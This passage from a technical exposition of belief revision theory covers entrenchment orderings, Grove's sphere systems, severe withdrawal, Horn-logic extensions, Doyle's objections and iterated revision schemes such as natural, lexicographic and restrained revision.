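The theorem also requires that going from an ordering to a contraction and back returns the original ordering. Suppose the contraction comes from an ordering, and p ∧ q is not a logical truth. By the contraction rule, an agent giving up p ∧ q keeps p exactly when p ranks above p ∧ q. Since p ∧ q ranks level with the less entrenched of p and q, this happens exactly when q < p. The entrenchment rule then gives p ≤ q in all other cases, which is the original ordering.

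In the opposite direction, suppose the ordering comes from a contraction. By the entrenchment rule, p < p ∨ q holds exactly when the agent keeps p ∨ q on giving up p. For an old belief q, the agent keeps p ∨ q exactly when it keeps q. If it keeps q, it keeps p ∨ q by closure. If it keeps p ∨ q, it also keeps p → q by recovery, and together these imply q.

The disjunction in the contraction rule therefore comes from recovery. Because recovery requires the agent to keep every conditional p → q, the agent keeps q exactly when it keeps p ∨ q.

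### The matching rule for revision

By the Levi identity, an agent that learns p first gives up ¬p and then adds p. It ends up believing q if K ÷ ¬p contains p → q. Applying the contraction rule to this conditional gives the revision rule, which Peppas and Williams (1995), in *Constructive Modelings for Theory Change*, state as follows:

q ∈ K * p if and only if ¬p < p → q or p is a contradiction.

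Suppose the agent in the ranked example learns ¬r. It comes to believe ¬h because ¬r → ¬h, which is equivalent to h → r, has rank 3, while r has rank 1. It does not come to believe h, because ¬r → h, which is equivalent to r ∨ h, has the same rank as r.

Lindström and Rabinowicz give an equivalent rule for consistent inputs that is easier to read. On learning p, the agent comes to believe q if it holds p → q more firmly than p → ¬q. An agent that believes it is raining believes both "if it is dry, Oscar wears his hat" and "if it is dry, Oscar does not wear his hat", because this kind of conditional is true whenever its "if" part is false. If the agent learns that it is dry, it can keep only one of these beliefs, and the ordering determines which.

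### Grove's spheres of possible worlds

Grove (1988), in *Two modellings for theory change*, reached a closely related result with possible worlds instead of sentences. He adapted a construction by the philosopher David Lewis, who had used nested sets of worlds to analyse conditionals such as "if it had rained, Oscar would have worn his hat". Lewis's sets surround a single world, the actual one. Grove's surround all the worlds that a belief set K leaves open. They form a sphere system if they meet four conditions:

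- Of any two spheres, one contains the other.
- The innermost sphere is the set of worlds that K leaves open.
- The outermost sphere is the set of all worlds.
- For every consistent sentence, there is a smallest sphere containing a world where that sentence is true.

The last condition matters only when there are infinitely many worlds. Without it, there could be ever smaller spheres containing worlds where p is true, and no smallest one.

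The spheres in the ranked example are {w1}, {w1, w4}, {w1, w4, w2} and the set of all four worlds. An agent that learns p moves to the worlds where p is true in the smallest sphere that contains any. An agent that gives up p keeps its old worlds and adds the nearest ones where p is false. If it gives up r, it adds w4, which again leaves Cn({r ↔ h}) as its belief set.

As in the table of ranks, a sentence's entrenchment is the distance from the centre to the nearest world where it is false. Distance here means only position in the nested spheres. So p ≤ q holds when q is true throughout every sphere where p is true throughout.

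The sphere model explains why the contraction rule works. The disjunction p ∨ q is false only where p and q are both false. If it ranks above p, the nearest world where both are false is further out than the nearest world where p is false. So q is true in all the nearest worlds where p is false, and adding them to the agent's open worlds preserves its belief in q. The revision rule works the same way, because p → q is false only where p is true and q is false.

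Makinson's review of *Two modellings for theory change* traces the connection with partial meet contraction to the fact that each remainder of K by a belief p corresponds to exactly one world where p is false. Grove had also shown that an ordering of sentences can represent revisions, but his proof relied on spheres. Makinson asked whether a direct proof was possible, and pointed to his paper with Gärdenfors for the answer.

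Rott and Pagnucco (1997), in *Severe Withdrawal (and Recovery)*, translate directly between the two structures. The sphere for a sentence p contains the worlds where every sentence more entrenched than p is true. In the example, the sentences more entrenched than r are r → h, r ↔ h, h → r and ⊤, all of which are true in w1 and w4, so the sphere for r is {w1, w4}. Translating an ordering into spheres and back returns the same ordering. Translating spheres into an ordering and back may return a slightly different sphere system, but the new system produces the same contractions. The systems can differ because some spheres do not affect any contraction and because, in an infinite language, some sets of worlds do not correspond to any belief set.

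Peppas and Williams replace the spheres with a ranking of models, the mathematical structures in which sentences are true or false. This extends the result to first-order logic, the logic of "all" and "some", where several models may fit the same complete description of the world. They also give the conditions under which an entrenchment ordering, a sphere system and a ranking of models yield the same revisions.

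### Comparing p with q: severe withdrawal

The common slogan that agents give up their least entrenched beliefs suggests a simpler contraction rule, which uses no disjunction. An agent that gives up p would keep a belief q if p < q. Rott had considered this rule, and he and Pagnucco developed it into an operation called severe withdrawal.

The two rules agree when the agent in the example gives up r, but they differ when it gives up r → h, which has rank 2. Under the contraction rule, the agent opens w2 and keeps Cn({r}). Under the simpler rule, it keeps only beliefs ranked above 2, which leaves Cn({h → r}). If it then adds r → h back, it believes r ↔ h but does not regain r or h, so the simpler rule violates recovery.

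Rott and Pagnucco argue that AGM contraction applies the agent's preferences inconsistently. When the agent gives up r → h, it keeps r, which has rank 1, and drops r ↔ h, which has rank 2. In terms of possible worlds, it now admits w2 but still rules out w4, which it considers more plausible. They propose instead that an agent that admits one world should also admit every world at least as plausible. Severe withdrawal satisfies this principle, because an agent that gives up p admits every world in the smallest sphere containing a world where p is false.

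A defender of the AGM rule can reply that admitting w4 does not help the agent give up r → h, because r → h is true at w4. Doubting that Oscar always wears his hat in the rain is no reason to doubt that it is raining. The disagreement is about whether the agent should admit a plausible world only if that world has some connection with the belief being given up.

The simpler rule removes too many beliefs. Suppose an agent thinks the hat has nothing to do with the weather. It starts from w1, considers w2 and w3, where it is wrong about one thing, equally plausible, and considers w4, where it is wrong about both, less plausible. Then r and h have rank 1 and r ∨ h has rank 2. Under the contraction rule, the agent can give up either r or h and keep the other, but under the simpler rule it loses both.

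Because p < q and q < p cannot both be true, at least one of any two beliefs that are not logical truths is lost when the agent gives up the other. This holds even for unrelated beliefs, such as the scholar's beliefs about her car and Shakespeare. The property is called expulsiveness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it highly implausible, and Rott and Pagnucco describe it as a "bitter pill" that they have to swallow because of their principles.

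An agent cannot have the advantages of both operations. Rott and Pagnucco prove that no contraction satisfies both the eight AGM postulates and the characteristic postulate of severe withdrawal, unless every belief in K other than the logical truths implies all the rest. The severe withdrawal postulate requires that if an agent loses p when it gives up q, then giving up p must preserve every belief that giving up q preserves. The outcomes of severe withdrawal therefore form a single chain. In the ranked example, there are four outcomes: K itself, Cn({r ↔ h}), Cn({h → r}) and the logical truths.

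As with other withdrawals, the choice does not affect revision, because adding ¬p removes the extra worlds. Among the withdrawals that yield a given AGM revision, exactly one is a severe withdrawal, and it never keeps more beliefs than the AGM contraction does. We get the severe withdrawal from the AGM contraction by keeping q when giving up p only if the contraction keeps q when giving up p ∧ q.

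Levi arrived at the same operation by a different route and calls it mild contraction, because it loses the least informational value by his final measure. An even harsher operation, in which the agent keeps only those members of K ÷ p that follow from p, yields the same revisions. Rott and Pagnucco reject it as counterintuitive, since there is no good reason to retain only consequences of the belief one wants to retract.

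Lindström and Rabinowicz reject recovery, so they use entrenchment to define revision but not contraction. To revise, the agent retreats to its strongest fallback compatible with the new information and then adds that information. They also hold that any reasonable contraction should lie between the AGM contraction and the severe withdrawal, and *A Brief Note About Rott Contraction* (1998) accordingly treats severe withdrawal as the lower limit. Fermé, Garapa, Nayak and colleagues (2024) study ring withdrawals, whose results lie between those two limits.

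### What the equivalence means

For a fixed belief set, the theorem matches contractions and orderings one to one. In the running example, K = Cn({r, h}) contains seven beliefs, up to logical equivalence, that the agent can give up. Three of them are false in just one world, so the agent has no choice about which world to open. Three are false in two worlds, which gives three options each, and r ∧ h is false in three worlds, which gives seven. The six basic postulates therefore allow 3 × 3 × 3 × 7 = 189 different contraction functions. There are only 13 ways to rank w2, w3 and w4 with ties allowed, so only 13 of the 189 also satisfy the supplementary postulates, and no entrenchment ordering produces any of the other 176.

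The theorem links the postulates to an ordering for each belief set separately. *Belief Revision and Rational Inference* observes that every postulate that mentions revision more than once uses the same belief set K each time. An ordering for K therefore does not constrain the ordering for the belief set the agent adopts next.

The theorem also does not settle whether the ordering explains why the agent gives up the beliefs it does or only summarises the agent's choices. Doyle attributes the first view to Gärdenfors. Economists face a similar question about preferences that they infer from what people buy.

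Since the two rules are inverses, no pattern of contractions can be evidence for one reading over another. But the explanatory reading needs more than an ordering, because the same ordering produces an AGM contraction by one rule and a severe withdrawal by another. An explanation of why an agent kept a belief therefore has to include the rule the agent used.

An ordering explains more if it comes from something other than the contractions themselves. A database manager might assign priorities to entries by the reliability of their sources before any conflict arises, and the priorities would then explain why the database lost one entry and not another. It is less clear that people have a settled view of how firmly they hold "it is four o'clock or there is life after death" before anyone asks them to give up a belief. Grove's version eases this difficulty, because an agent that ranks alternatives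 by plausibility thereby ranks every disjunction, but the agent may still not have ranked the alternatives before it had to choose.

### Logics weaker than classical logic

The proof uses negations, disjunctions and conditionals at almost every step. Many of the knowledge representation languages used in computer science lack some of these, partly to make reasoning faster. In *General Belief Revision*, Delgrande, Peppas and Woltran ask how much of the result still holds in such languages.

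Horn logic is one of their main examples. Its sentences are conjunctions of clauses, each a disjunction with at most one unnegated simple sentence. An agent can express r, r → h and ¬r ∨ ¬h in this logic, but not r ∨ h. If a Horn sentence is true in w2, where only r is true, and in w3, where only h is true, then it is also true in w4, where neither is.

A ranking of worlds can then produce revisions that violate the postulates. Suppose the earlier agent, which considers w2 and w3 equally plausible and w4 less so, learns ¬r ∨ ¬h. In classical logic it concludes that exactly one of r and h is true. No set of Horn sentences expresses this, and the strongest set that is true in both w2 and w3 is also true in w4. If the agent now adds ¬r, it has no opinion about the hat. If it had learned ¬r at the start, it would have moved to w3 and believed h, so the two results violate superexpansion.

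The connection also fails in the other direction, because some Horn revisions satisfy all eight postulates but come from no ranking. In classical logic, how an agent revises by p ∨ q shows whether it considers the nearest worlds with p at least as plausible as the nearest worlds with q. When the language lacks that disjunction, the agent's comparisons can form a cycle, with p ahead of q, q ahead of s, and s ahead of p.

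Delgrande and colleagues repair the result by adding a postulate, (Acyc), that rules out such circles, and a condition, regularity, that restricts the rankings. A revision then satisfies the enlarged list of postulates exactly when it comes from a regular ranking of worlds. Neither addition excludes anything in classical propositional logic, so the new theorem extends the old one.

The repaired theorem requires only that a logic have sentences, a finite number of worlds (at least two), and a record of which sentences are true in which worlds. For any two worlds, some sentence must be true in the first and false in the second. Sentences need no internal structure. The theorem covers Horn logic, several kinds of logic program, and a minimal system in which agents can believe only simple sentences, their negations and conjunctions of these. Its main limitation compared with Grove's original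 theorem is that it doesn't cover logics with infinitely many worlds.

The link between revision and a ranking of worlds carries over to Horn logic, but the link between contraction and entrenchment carries over less well. The Levi and Harper identities both use ¬p, and the negation of a Horn sentence is often not a Horn sentence. The aim of contraction also becomes ambiguous. In classical logic, giving up beliefs so that the rest no longer imply p is interchangeable with giving up beliefs so that the rest are consistent with a new sentence, but in Horn logic these are different tasks.

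According to Delgrande and colleagues, existing work on Horn contraction either arrives at different postulates or uses sentences from outside Horn logic, and it is unclear whether any contraction in such weak logics can satisfy all the AGM postulates. Remainders seem to adapt naturally to Horn logic, while entrenchment takes more effort, perhaps because the contraction rule ranks p ∨ q, which may not be a Horn sentence.

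The AGM constructions can sometimes work in logics weaker than classical logic. Greg Restall and John Slaney adapted entrenchment, partial meet contraction and sphere systems to a logic in which a sentence can be both true and false, or neither. They used the Levi identity to obtain revisions from contractions, although the Harper identity fails in this logic.

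## What the postulates leave undecided

An agent that satisfies the AGM postulates changes its beliefs according to some entrenchment ordering, but the postulates allow any ordering that meets the five entrenchment conditions. Some of these orderings describe agents that hardly anyone would call rational.

### An agent that forgets

Suppose an agent adds a new sentence to its beliefs if the two are compatible, and otherwise throws away everything it believed:

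K * p = K + p if ¬p ∉ K, and K * p = Cn({p}) if ¬p ∈ K.

This agent satisfies the six basic postulates, including vacuity, because it forgets nothing when p is compatible with K. The supplementary postulates compare K * (p ∧ q) with (K * p) + q, and there are three cases:

1. If K is compatible with p ∧ q, both sets are K + (p ∧ q).
2. If K contradicts p, both sets are Cn({p ∧ q}).
3. If K is compatible with p but not with p ∧ q, then K * p contains ¬q. Subexpansion does not apply, and superexpansion holds because (K * p) + q contains every sentence.

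Gärdenfors reports that when an agent using full meet contraction and the Levi identity learns something that contradicts its beliefs, it ends up believing only the new information and its logical consequences. In Grove's model, this agent has only two spheres, the worlds that its belief set K leaves open and the set of all worlds, so it considers all the worlds it has ruled out equally plausible. If it believes that its bus leaves at 9:05 and learns that it leaves at 9:10, it also loses its belief about its own address.

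An agent that never ranks two worlds equally has the opposite fault, since it has an opinion on everything once it learns when the bus leaves. Its highest-ranked world where the bus leaves at ten past may be one where Sweden lies outside Europe. On learning that the bus leaves at ten past, it would then conclude that Sweden is not in Europe, and still satisfy all eight postulates. Doyle considers the two extremes, full meet and maxichoice contraction, and concludes that the postulates capture a "really very weak" notion of rational contraction.

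Gärdenfors agrees that the postulates do not determine a unique revision, but thinks they should not, because logical properties alone cannot settle which beliefs to give up. The axioms of probability similarly leave an agent's initial probabilities open. The reply is fair, but it means that satisfying the postulates is little evidence that an agent revises its beliefs well, which also requires a good ranking.

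### Counting the rankings

The agent that believes r and h can rank its three dual atoms in 13 ways. Six of these rankings have no ties. Another six have one tied pair, since any of the three pairs can tie and stand either above or below the remaining dual atom. In the last ranking, all three are tied.

If the agent learns ¬r, its beliefs about the hat depend only on the relative ranking of w3 and w4. It concludes that Oscar wears his hat under five of the 13 rankings, that he is bareheaded under another five, and neither under the remaining three.

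The number of rankings rises steeply with the number of simple sentences. The table covers an agent that has an opinion on everything its language can express:

| Simple sentences | Dual atoms | Beliefs, up to equivalence | Possible rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 8 | 13 |
| 3 | 7 | 128 | 47,293 |
| 4 | 15 | 32,768 | about 230 trillion |

These figures are for a single belief set, and the postulates let an agent use an unrelated ranking for each belief set it might hold. The language of r and h has fifteen consistent belief sets. Four leave open one world and allow 13 rankings each, six leave open two worlds and allow 3 each, and the other five allow only one ranking each. The postulates therefore allow 13⁴ × 3⁶, or 20,820,969, ways to assign rankings to all the consistent belief sets.

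### Ranking only the dual atoms

Doyle (1992), in *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision*, reports a result by Gärdenfors and Makinson that ranking the dual atoms is enough to represent the ordering of a finite belief set. The ranks for rain and Oscar's hat came from the three dual atoms in this way. The agent may rank the dual atoms in any order, because none of them follows from the others. With three simple sentences, ranking seven dual atoms fixes the position of all 128 beliefs.

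The saving is limited because the number of dual atoms can grow exponentially with the number of simple sentences in the language. An agent with an opinion on everything has 1,023 to rank if its language has ten simple sentences, and more than a million if it has twenty. Having fewer opinions helps only a little. An agent that believes just one of ten simple sentences has ruled out half of the 1,024 worlds, so it still has 512 dual atoms to rank.

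Dual atoms are also hard to judge. Each is a disjunction that mentions every simple sentence in the language, and to rank it the agent must decide how plausible one complete description of the world is. Few people have such views about twenty subjects at once. Doyle adds that, besides the problem of size, an agent must be able to compute with the ordering quickly.

The agent can rank worlds by a short rule instead of a long list. For example, it might count how many of its simple beliefs are false in each world. This rule ranks w2 and w3 equally and w4 below them, so an agent that learns ¬r moves to w3 and still believes that Oscar wears his hat.

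However, the result depends on which sentences count as simple. Suppose the language has m, "Oscar's hat suits the weather", in place of h, where a hat suits the rain and a bare head suits a dry day. The new language can express everything the old one could, since h is equivalent to r ↔ m. But in w4 only r is false, while in w3 both r and m are. The same rule now takes the agent to w4, so the agent concludes that Oscar is bareheaded. When worlds are ranked by counting mistakes, choosing a vocabulary therefore implicitly chooses the ranking.

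### Combining partial criteria

Gärdenfors takes the results about entrenchment to suggest that constructing a good revision function reduces to finding a good ordering. Doyle (2010) objects in *Toward a quantitative theory of belief change* that theories of entrenchment do not explain why or how one belief becomes more entrenched than another, and so have "little or no predictive power".

People usually explain why they kept one belief and gave up another by citing a particular criterion. Doyle lists several. A belief may be more specific than its rival, more recent, longer held, more probable, or from a source with more authority. Each could help determine a ranking, but there are two difficulties.

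Specificity, probability and authority are partial criteria for ranking beliefs. Two beliefs may be specific in different respects, so that neither is more specific than the other. An agent does not know the probability of every sentence, and no authority has an opinion on every question.

The criteria for choosing which beliefs to keep also conflict. Favoring recent beliefs, for example, is the opposite of favoring long-held ones. Doyle's main example comes from research on default reasoning, which studies the conclusions people draw in the absence of contrary evidence. It is reasonable to expect Quakers to be pacifists and Republicans not to be, but Richard Nixon was both. Preferring the more specific rule does not settle whether to expect him to be a pacifist, because neither group is part of the other.

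Doyle wants a method that resolves such conflicts automatically, since nobody can foresee all of them and people keep finding new criteria. He compares the task with voting. Each criterion is like a voter who ranks some of the alternatives, and the method has to turn these votes into one ranking. He proposes five conditions:

- **Collective rationality.** The method accepts any set of criteria, partial or complete, and produces a transitive ranking from them.
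- **Pareto principle.** If some criterion favours A over B and none favours B over A, the ranking puts A above B.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** How the ranking compares A and B depends only on how the criteria compare those two.
- **No dictator.** No single criterion prevails over all the others in every case.
- **Conflict resolution.** If any criterion compares A and B, the final ranking compares them too.

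The economist Kenneth Arrow had proved that no method satisfies the first four conditions when there are more than two alternatives and every voter ranks them all. Doyle and Michael Wellman extended the result to partial criteria by adding the fifth condition. Majority rule works well with only two alternatives, but an agent that changes its mind usually has more than two.

Majority rule shows what goes wrong. Suppose the agent with belief set K learns ¬(r ∧ h) and has to compare w2, w3 and w4, using three criteria:

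| Criterion | Most plausible | Next | Least plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | w2 | w3 | w4 |
| Recency | w3 | w4 | w2 |
| Probability | w4 | w2 | w3 |

Two of the three criteria rank w2 above w3, two rank w3 above w4, and two rank w4 above w2. The majority preference is therefore cyclic, and no world is best. Under Doyle's provisional definitions, an agent with no best option keeps its old beliefs when it tries to give up a sentence, and ends up with the inconsistent belief set when it tries to revise.

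Other methods avoid the circle by violating a different condition. The agent could give each world points for its place in each row, but then how w2 compares with w3 may depend on where w4 ranks. It could also put the criteria in order of priority and use each one only when those before it don't settle the comparison. Doyle counts this as a dictatorship and expects that someone would have to keep adjusting the priorities by hand.

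An agent with conflicting criteria can still revise its beliefs in accordance with the AGM postulates, because any method that produces a complete ranking of the worlds is enough to satisfy them. Doyle acknowledges that a method may produce such a ranking while violating the Pareto principle, the independence condition or the ban on dictators. The theorem concerns whether the ranking fairly reflects the criteria behind it.

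Some of Arrow's conditions are also less compelling for criteria than for voters. An agent that always trusts authority over recency may be using its information poorly, but it doesn't wrong anyone the way a dictator wrongs other citizens. Arrow's framework also uses only each voter's ranking of the alternatives. An agent that knew how strongly each criterion favoured one world over another could add up the strengths, provided that it had a common scale for authority and recency. Doyle suggests restricting the kinds of preference that the method has to handle, but leaves open whether the theorem would still hold.

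Doyle also objects that no fixed complete ordering can express a majority vote among beliefs. In his example, a thousand beliefs of roughly equal value conflict with one belief ranked slightly higher, and an agent that protects its highest-ranked belief keeps that one and discards the thousand. The objection applies to Nebel's relevance orderings, which rank only the beliefs that someone has written down, but not to entrenchment, which also ranks disjunctions. An agent that ranks worlds by how many of these beliefs are false in them has a complete entrenchment ordering and would keep the thousand.

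### Is minimal change a demand of logic?

Doyle's wider objection concerns informational economy. Logic deals with whether beliefs are consistent and inferences sound, and an agent can drop half its beliefs for no reason without violating either requirement. Doyle points out, and Gärdenfors acknowledges, that the argument for keeping them is economic. Beliefs are useful and take effort to acquire, so discarding them is wasteful.

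Doyle thinks that if the argument is economic, the theory should use the economic notion of rationality, on which a rational agent chooses an option it likes at least as much as every other. He therefore lets an agent that gives up p choose from all the belief sets contained in K that lack p, not just the largest ones, called remainders. The agent has a complete and transitive preference among these sets and may prefer a smaller one.

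It sometimes seems sensible to do without knowledge or to tolerate inconsistency. Winston Smith, in George Orwell's *1984*, would be better off without some of his knowledge, since he cannot hide it for ever and will be tortured if he reveals it. Removing every inconsistency may also take longer than it is worth. Many people would rather not know that their employer is a criminal unless they also have enough evidence for a conviction.

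Doyle examines which contraction postulates an agent can still violate if it always chooses one of its most preferred belief sets:

| Condition | Can it fail? | How |
|---|---|---|
| Closure, inclusion, success | No | |
| Vacuity | Yes | The agent takes the opportunity to drop a belief it would rather not have. |
| Recovery | Yes | The agent drops an unwanted belief along with p, and adding p does not restore it. |
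| Extensionality, conjunctive overlap, conjunctive inclusion | Yes | The agent likes several belief sets equally and does not always choose the same one. |
| Levi and Harper identities | Yes | The agent wants one belief only if it also has another. |

As an example of the last row, suppose an agent believes that its employer is a criminal and that there is no proof. If it stops believing that there is no proof, it also drops the belief about its employer, which it finds painful and cannot act on. If it learns that there is proof, it keeps that belief. Under the Levi identity, the agent would have to drop the belief in the second case too, because revision begins with the same contraction, giving up the belief that there is no proof.

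The failures of the two conjunction postulates are less serious than Doyle's proof suggests. Any belief set that lacks p also lacks p ∧ q, so whatever the agent liked best when it gave up p is still available when it gives up p ∧ q. These postulates can therefore fail only if the agent breaks ties differently on different occasions. Doyle's counterexamples do not work because their preferences lack the relevant ties. Vacuity and recovery, the two contraction postulates that protect old beliefs from unnecessary loss, can fail without any ties.

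Doyle also proves that all eight postulates and both identities hold again if the agent always prefers more belief to less. All its best options are then remainders. The proof again needs an assumption about ties, because an agent indifferent between remainders could choose Cn({h}) when it gives up r ∧ h and Cn({r ↔ h}) when it gives up r, which violates conjunctive inclusion. If the agent breaks ties consistently, the result supports Doyle's claim that the AGM theory depends on assuming that believing more is better, an assumption he calls generally plausible but occasionally dubious.

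A defender of the AGM theory can accept the diagnosis but reject the alternative. Winston Smith wants to forget for reasons unrelated to whether his beliefs are true, and dropping beliefs because they are painful is wishful thinking. Levi's informational value also lets some beliefs matter more than others, but only for the purposes of inquiry. Doyle's computational cases are harder to dismiss, because an agent that cannot finish a revision in time has to settle for an incomplete one.

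Doyle also disagrees with the AGM theory about indifference. If the agent that believes r and h ranks w3 and w4 equally, partial meet contraction keeps only what the two tied remainders share, so the agent has no opinion about the hat after learning that the day is dry. Doyle considers this suboptimal, because the shared part is usually not one of the agent's preferred belief sets, and he would let the agent pick either remainder. Picking makes sense for a traveller who has to take one of two equally good routes, but an agent with no evidence about the hat doesn't have to believe either that Oscar is wearing it or that he isn't.

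### Revision with more than one permitted result

Lindström and Rabinowicz also give up the requirement of a single result, but they do so because they let an agent leave some sentences uncompared in entrenchment. They treat revision as a relation between an old belief set, an input and each belief set the agent may adopt.

If the entrenchment ordering is complete, the fallbacks an agent can retreat to are nested like Grove's spheres, and exactly one is the strongest compatible with the input. Without completeness, two fallbacks can overlap without either containing the other, so there may be several strongest compatible ones. The agent may choose any of these and add the input to it.

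Suppose the agent knows that Oscar usually wears his hat only in the rain, but vaguely remembers seeing him leave the house with his hat on. It cannot say whether w3 or w4 is more plausible, though it finds both more plausible than w2. One fallback leaves open w1 and w4, and another leaves open w1 and w3. On learning ¬r, the agent may conclude either that Oscar is bareheaded or that he is wearing his hat, depending on which fallback it uses.

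An agent that cannot compare w3 and w4 is not allowed to suspend judgement, because the fallback that leaves open w1, w3 and w4 is weaker than it needs to be. An agent that ranked w3 and w4 equally would have to suspend judgement. The difference is surprising because an agent that cannot compare two possibilities seems to have at least as much reason for caution as one that finds them equally plausible. Doyle notes that a cautious agent can still keep only what all the permitted results have in common.

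The agent in the Verdi, Bizet and Satie example took this cautious approach. It left some worlds uncompared and kept every world that no other was ranked above, and so it violated vacuity. Lindström and Rabinowicz keep vacuity, since their axioms require plain expansion whenever the input is compatible with the agent's beliefs. On learning that Verdi and Bizet are compatriots, their agent may conclude that both are Italian or that both are French, but it does not leave the question open. An agent with an incomplete ordering can therefore satisfy vacuity in this case by forming an opinion that its evidence does not favour.

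Incomplete orderings come from disagreement between complete ones, so an agent could instead hold a set of complete orderings and accept any result that one of them gives. Lindström and Rabinowicz show that this is more permissive than using a single incomplete ordering. For example, one ordering might put w4 above w3 while another ranks them equally. An agent that holds both and learns ¬r may either believe that Oscar is bareheaded or suspend judgement. With the single incomplete ordering on which the two agree, it must believe that he is bareheaded. Lindström and Rabinowicz still prefer a single ordering, because they find it unclear what it would mean for an agent to have several and whether it would vacillate between them.

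The seven axioms for relational revision are equivalent to the eight AGM postulates when each revision has only one permitted result. Every system of entrenchment orderings, complete or not, gives a relation that satisfies the axioms, and the orderings can be recovered from that relation. But some relations that satisfy the axioms do not come from any such system.

The ranked example (w1, then w4, w2 and w3) contains such a case. If the agent may retreat to any fallback compatible with the input, even one weaker than necessary, then on learning ¬r it may either move to w4 or retreat to the set of all worlds and have no opinion about the hat. All seven axioms hold, yet the second result gives up more than the ordering requires. Lindström and Rabinowicz did not find a satisfactory list of axioms that excludes such agents, and left the problem open.

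## Revising more than once

An agent that satisfies the AGM postulates revises its beliefs using a belief set, an ordering and a new sentence, but the result is only a new belief set. The next revision needs an ordering for that new set, and the theory does not supply one. *Non-monotonic Reasoning and the Reversibility of Belief Change* (2013) reports that Spohn made this objection in 1988. He argued that an account of iterated revision has to include the ranking of worlds after each change.

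The agent cannot keep its old ordering. In the ranked example, when it learns ¬r, it moves from w1 to w4 and stops believing r. Minimality then requires r to be at the bottom of its ordering, but the old ordering gives r rank 1 and puts ¬r at the bottom.

The postulates cover one kind of sequence. If q is compatible with K * p, then (K * p) * q is the same as K * (p ∧ q), so an agent whose new information never contradicts its beliefs ends up with the same beliefs as if it had learned everything at once. The difficulty starts when new information contradicts the agent's beliefs. *Sequences of Revisions* (Boutilier 1992) describes a diagnosis in which one test points to a fault in component A and a later test points to a fault in B instead. It would not make sense to revise by the conjunction of the two results, but the first may still affect how the agent should revise by the second.

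Fixing a single selection function in advance for all belief sets would not constrain the second revision any further. The usual definition rules out such a function, because the function must return K itself when there are no remainders and so has to differ from one belief set to another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a slightly altered definition that allows one, but the resulting revisions need not satisfy anything beyond the AGM postulates.

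### Two ways to update the ranking

Boutilier's natural revision changes the ranking as little as the postulates allow. The most plausible worlds where the new sentence is true move to the top, and the others keep their order. In lexicographic revision, which Abhaya Nayak proposed in 1994, every world where the new sentence is true moves above every world where it is false, and each group keeps its old order.

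Suppose the agent in the ranked example learns that it is not raining (¬r), and then that Oscar wears his hat (h):

| Stage | Natural revision | Lexicographic revision |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | w1, w4, w2, w3 | w1, w4, w2, w3 |
| After learning ¬r | w4, w1, w2, w3 | w4, w3, w1, w2 |
| After learning h | w1, w4, w2, w3 | w3, w1, w4, w2 |
| Final belief about the weather | It rains | It does not rain |

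Both agents satisfy all eight AGM postulates at each step, because each adopts the beliefs that hold in all the most plausible worlds consistent with the new information. Their beliefs agree after the first step but contradict each other after the second.

The second piece of news forces the agent to give up one of two beliefs. One is that it is dry, which the agent has just learned. The other is h → r, that Oscar wears his hat only in the rain, which it has always held more firmly than anything except logical truths. Natural revision gives up the belief that it is dry, while lexicographic revision gives up h → r. Natural revision also returns the agent to the ranking it had before learning that it was dry.

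Either answer can be sensible. If the agent looked out of the window and saw a dry street, it should not conclude from a hat that it is raining. If it only heard a passer-by remark that the rain had stopped, the hat is a good reason to doubt the remark.

Boutilier defends natural revision as an extension of informational economy to conditional beliefs, which are beliefs about what the agent would accept if it learned something. He proves that natural revision preserves as many of these as the AGM postulates permit. The best-known objection comes from the computer scientists Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl. In their example, someone sees a strange animal that looks like a bird, notices that it is red, and then hears from an expert that it is not a bird. Under natural revision, they must stop believing that it is red, although its colour has nothing to do with whether it is a bird. This happens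 because, when an input contradicts the agent's beliefs, natural revision cancels every earlier input back to the last point at which the new one would have been compatible with those beliefs.

Jin and Thielscher argue in *Iterated Belief Revision, Revised* (2006) that lexicographic revision goes wrong in the opposite way. In their example, Alice's parents taught her that liars are not good people. After a date with Bob she believes that he is good, and then a reliable friend tells her that he lies. Lexicographic revision requires her to conclude that Bob is a good person who lies, however firmly she believed her parents. Giving up her belief that Bob is good would be at least as reasonable.

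### The Darwiche–Pearl postulates

Darwiche and Pearl (1997), in *On the Logic of Iterated Belief Revision*, argue that the AGM postulates are too weak to preserve conditional beliefs properly, and they add four more. In these postulates, K stands for an epistemic state, which includes a ranking. Each postulate is equivalent to a condition on how the ranking may change when the agent learns p.

| Postulate | In symbols | Condition on the ranking |
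|---|---|---|
| DP1 | If q implies p, then (K * p) * q = K * q | Worlds where p is true keep their order. |
| DP2 | If q implies ¬p, then (K * p) * q = K * q | Worlds where p is false keep their order. |
| DP3 | If p ∈ K * q, then p ∈ (K * p) * q | A world with p that ranked above a world without p still does. |
| DP4 | If ¬p ∉ K * q, then ¬p ∉ (K * p) * q | A world with p that ranked at least as high as a world without p still does. |

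Under DP1, a more specific input makes an earlier, more general one redundant. Under DP2, an input that contradicts an earlier one cancels the earlier one's effect. Under DP3 and DP4, learning p cannot make p harder to believe later.

These conditions exclude some odd behaviour. Suppose the agent learns ¬r, swaps w1 and w2 in its ranking for no reason, and then learns r. It would now believe that Oscar is bareheaded, though it has learned nothing about the hat. DP2 forbids the swap, so the agent returns to its original beliefs when it learns r.

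However, the new postulates do not determine what the agent should believe after learning ¬r and then h. The first input puts w4 alone at the top, and the AGM postulates allow all 13 rankings of the other three worlds. DP2 keeps w1 above w2, which leaves five places for w3, and the other three new postulates exclude none of them. If w3 is above w1, the agent believes that it is dry. If w3 and w1 are level, the agent has no opinion about the weather. In the remaining three cases, the agent believes that it rains.

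Natural and lexicographic revision both satisfy the four postulates. Booth and Meyer (2011) describe them in *Admissible and Restrained Revision* as the two extremes of the Darwiche–Pearl framework, since natural revision changes the ranking least and lexicographic revision changes it most.

### Disputes over the new postulates

Since natural revision satisfies all four postulates, they do not solve the problem of the red bird. Booth and Meyer, and Jin and Thielscher, therefore add a postulate that the latter call Independence:

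If ¬p ∉ K * q, then p ∈ (K * p) * q.

An agent that learns p and then q must still believe p if learning q alone would not have led it to reject p. In the example, learning only that the animal is not a bird would not have led the agent to think that it is not red, so the agent must still believe that it is red.

Independence excludes natural revision, and Booth and Meyer propose restrained revision instead. The most plausible worlds where the new sentence p is true move to the top, as in natural revision. The other worlds keep their order, except that a world with p now ranks above any world without p that it was tied with. This is the smallest change to the ranking that satisfies Independence and the other postulates.

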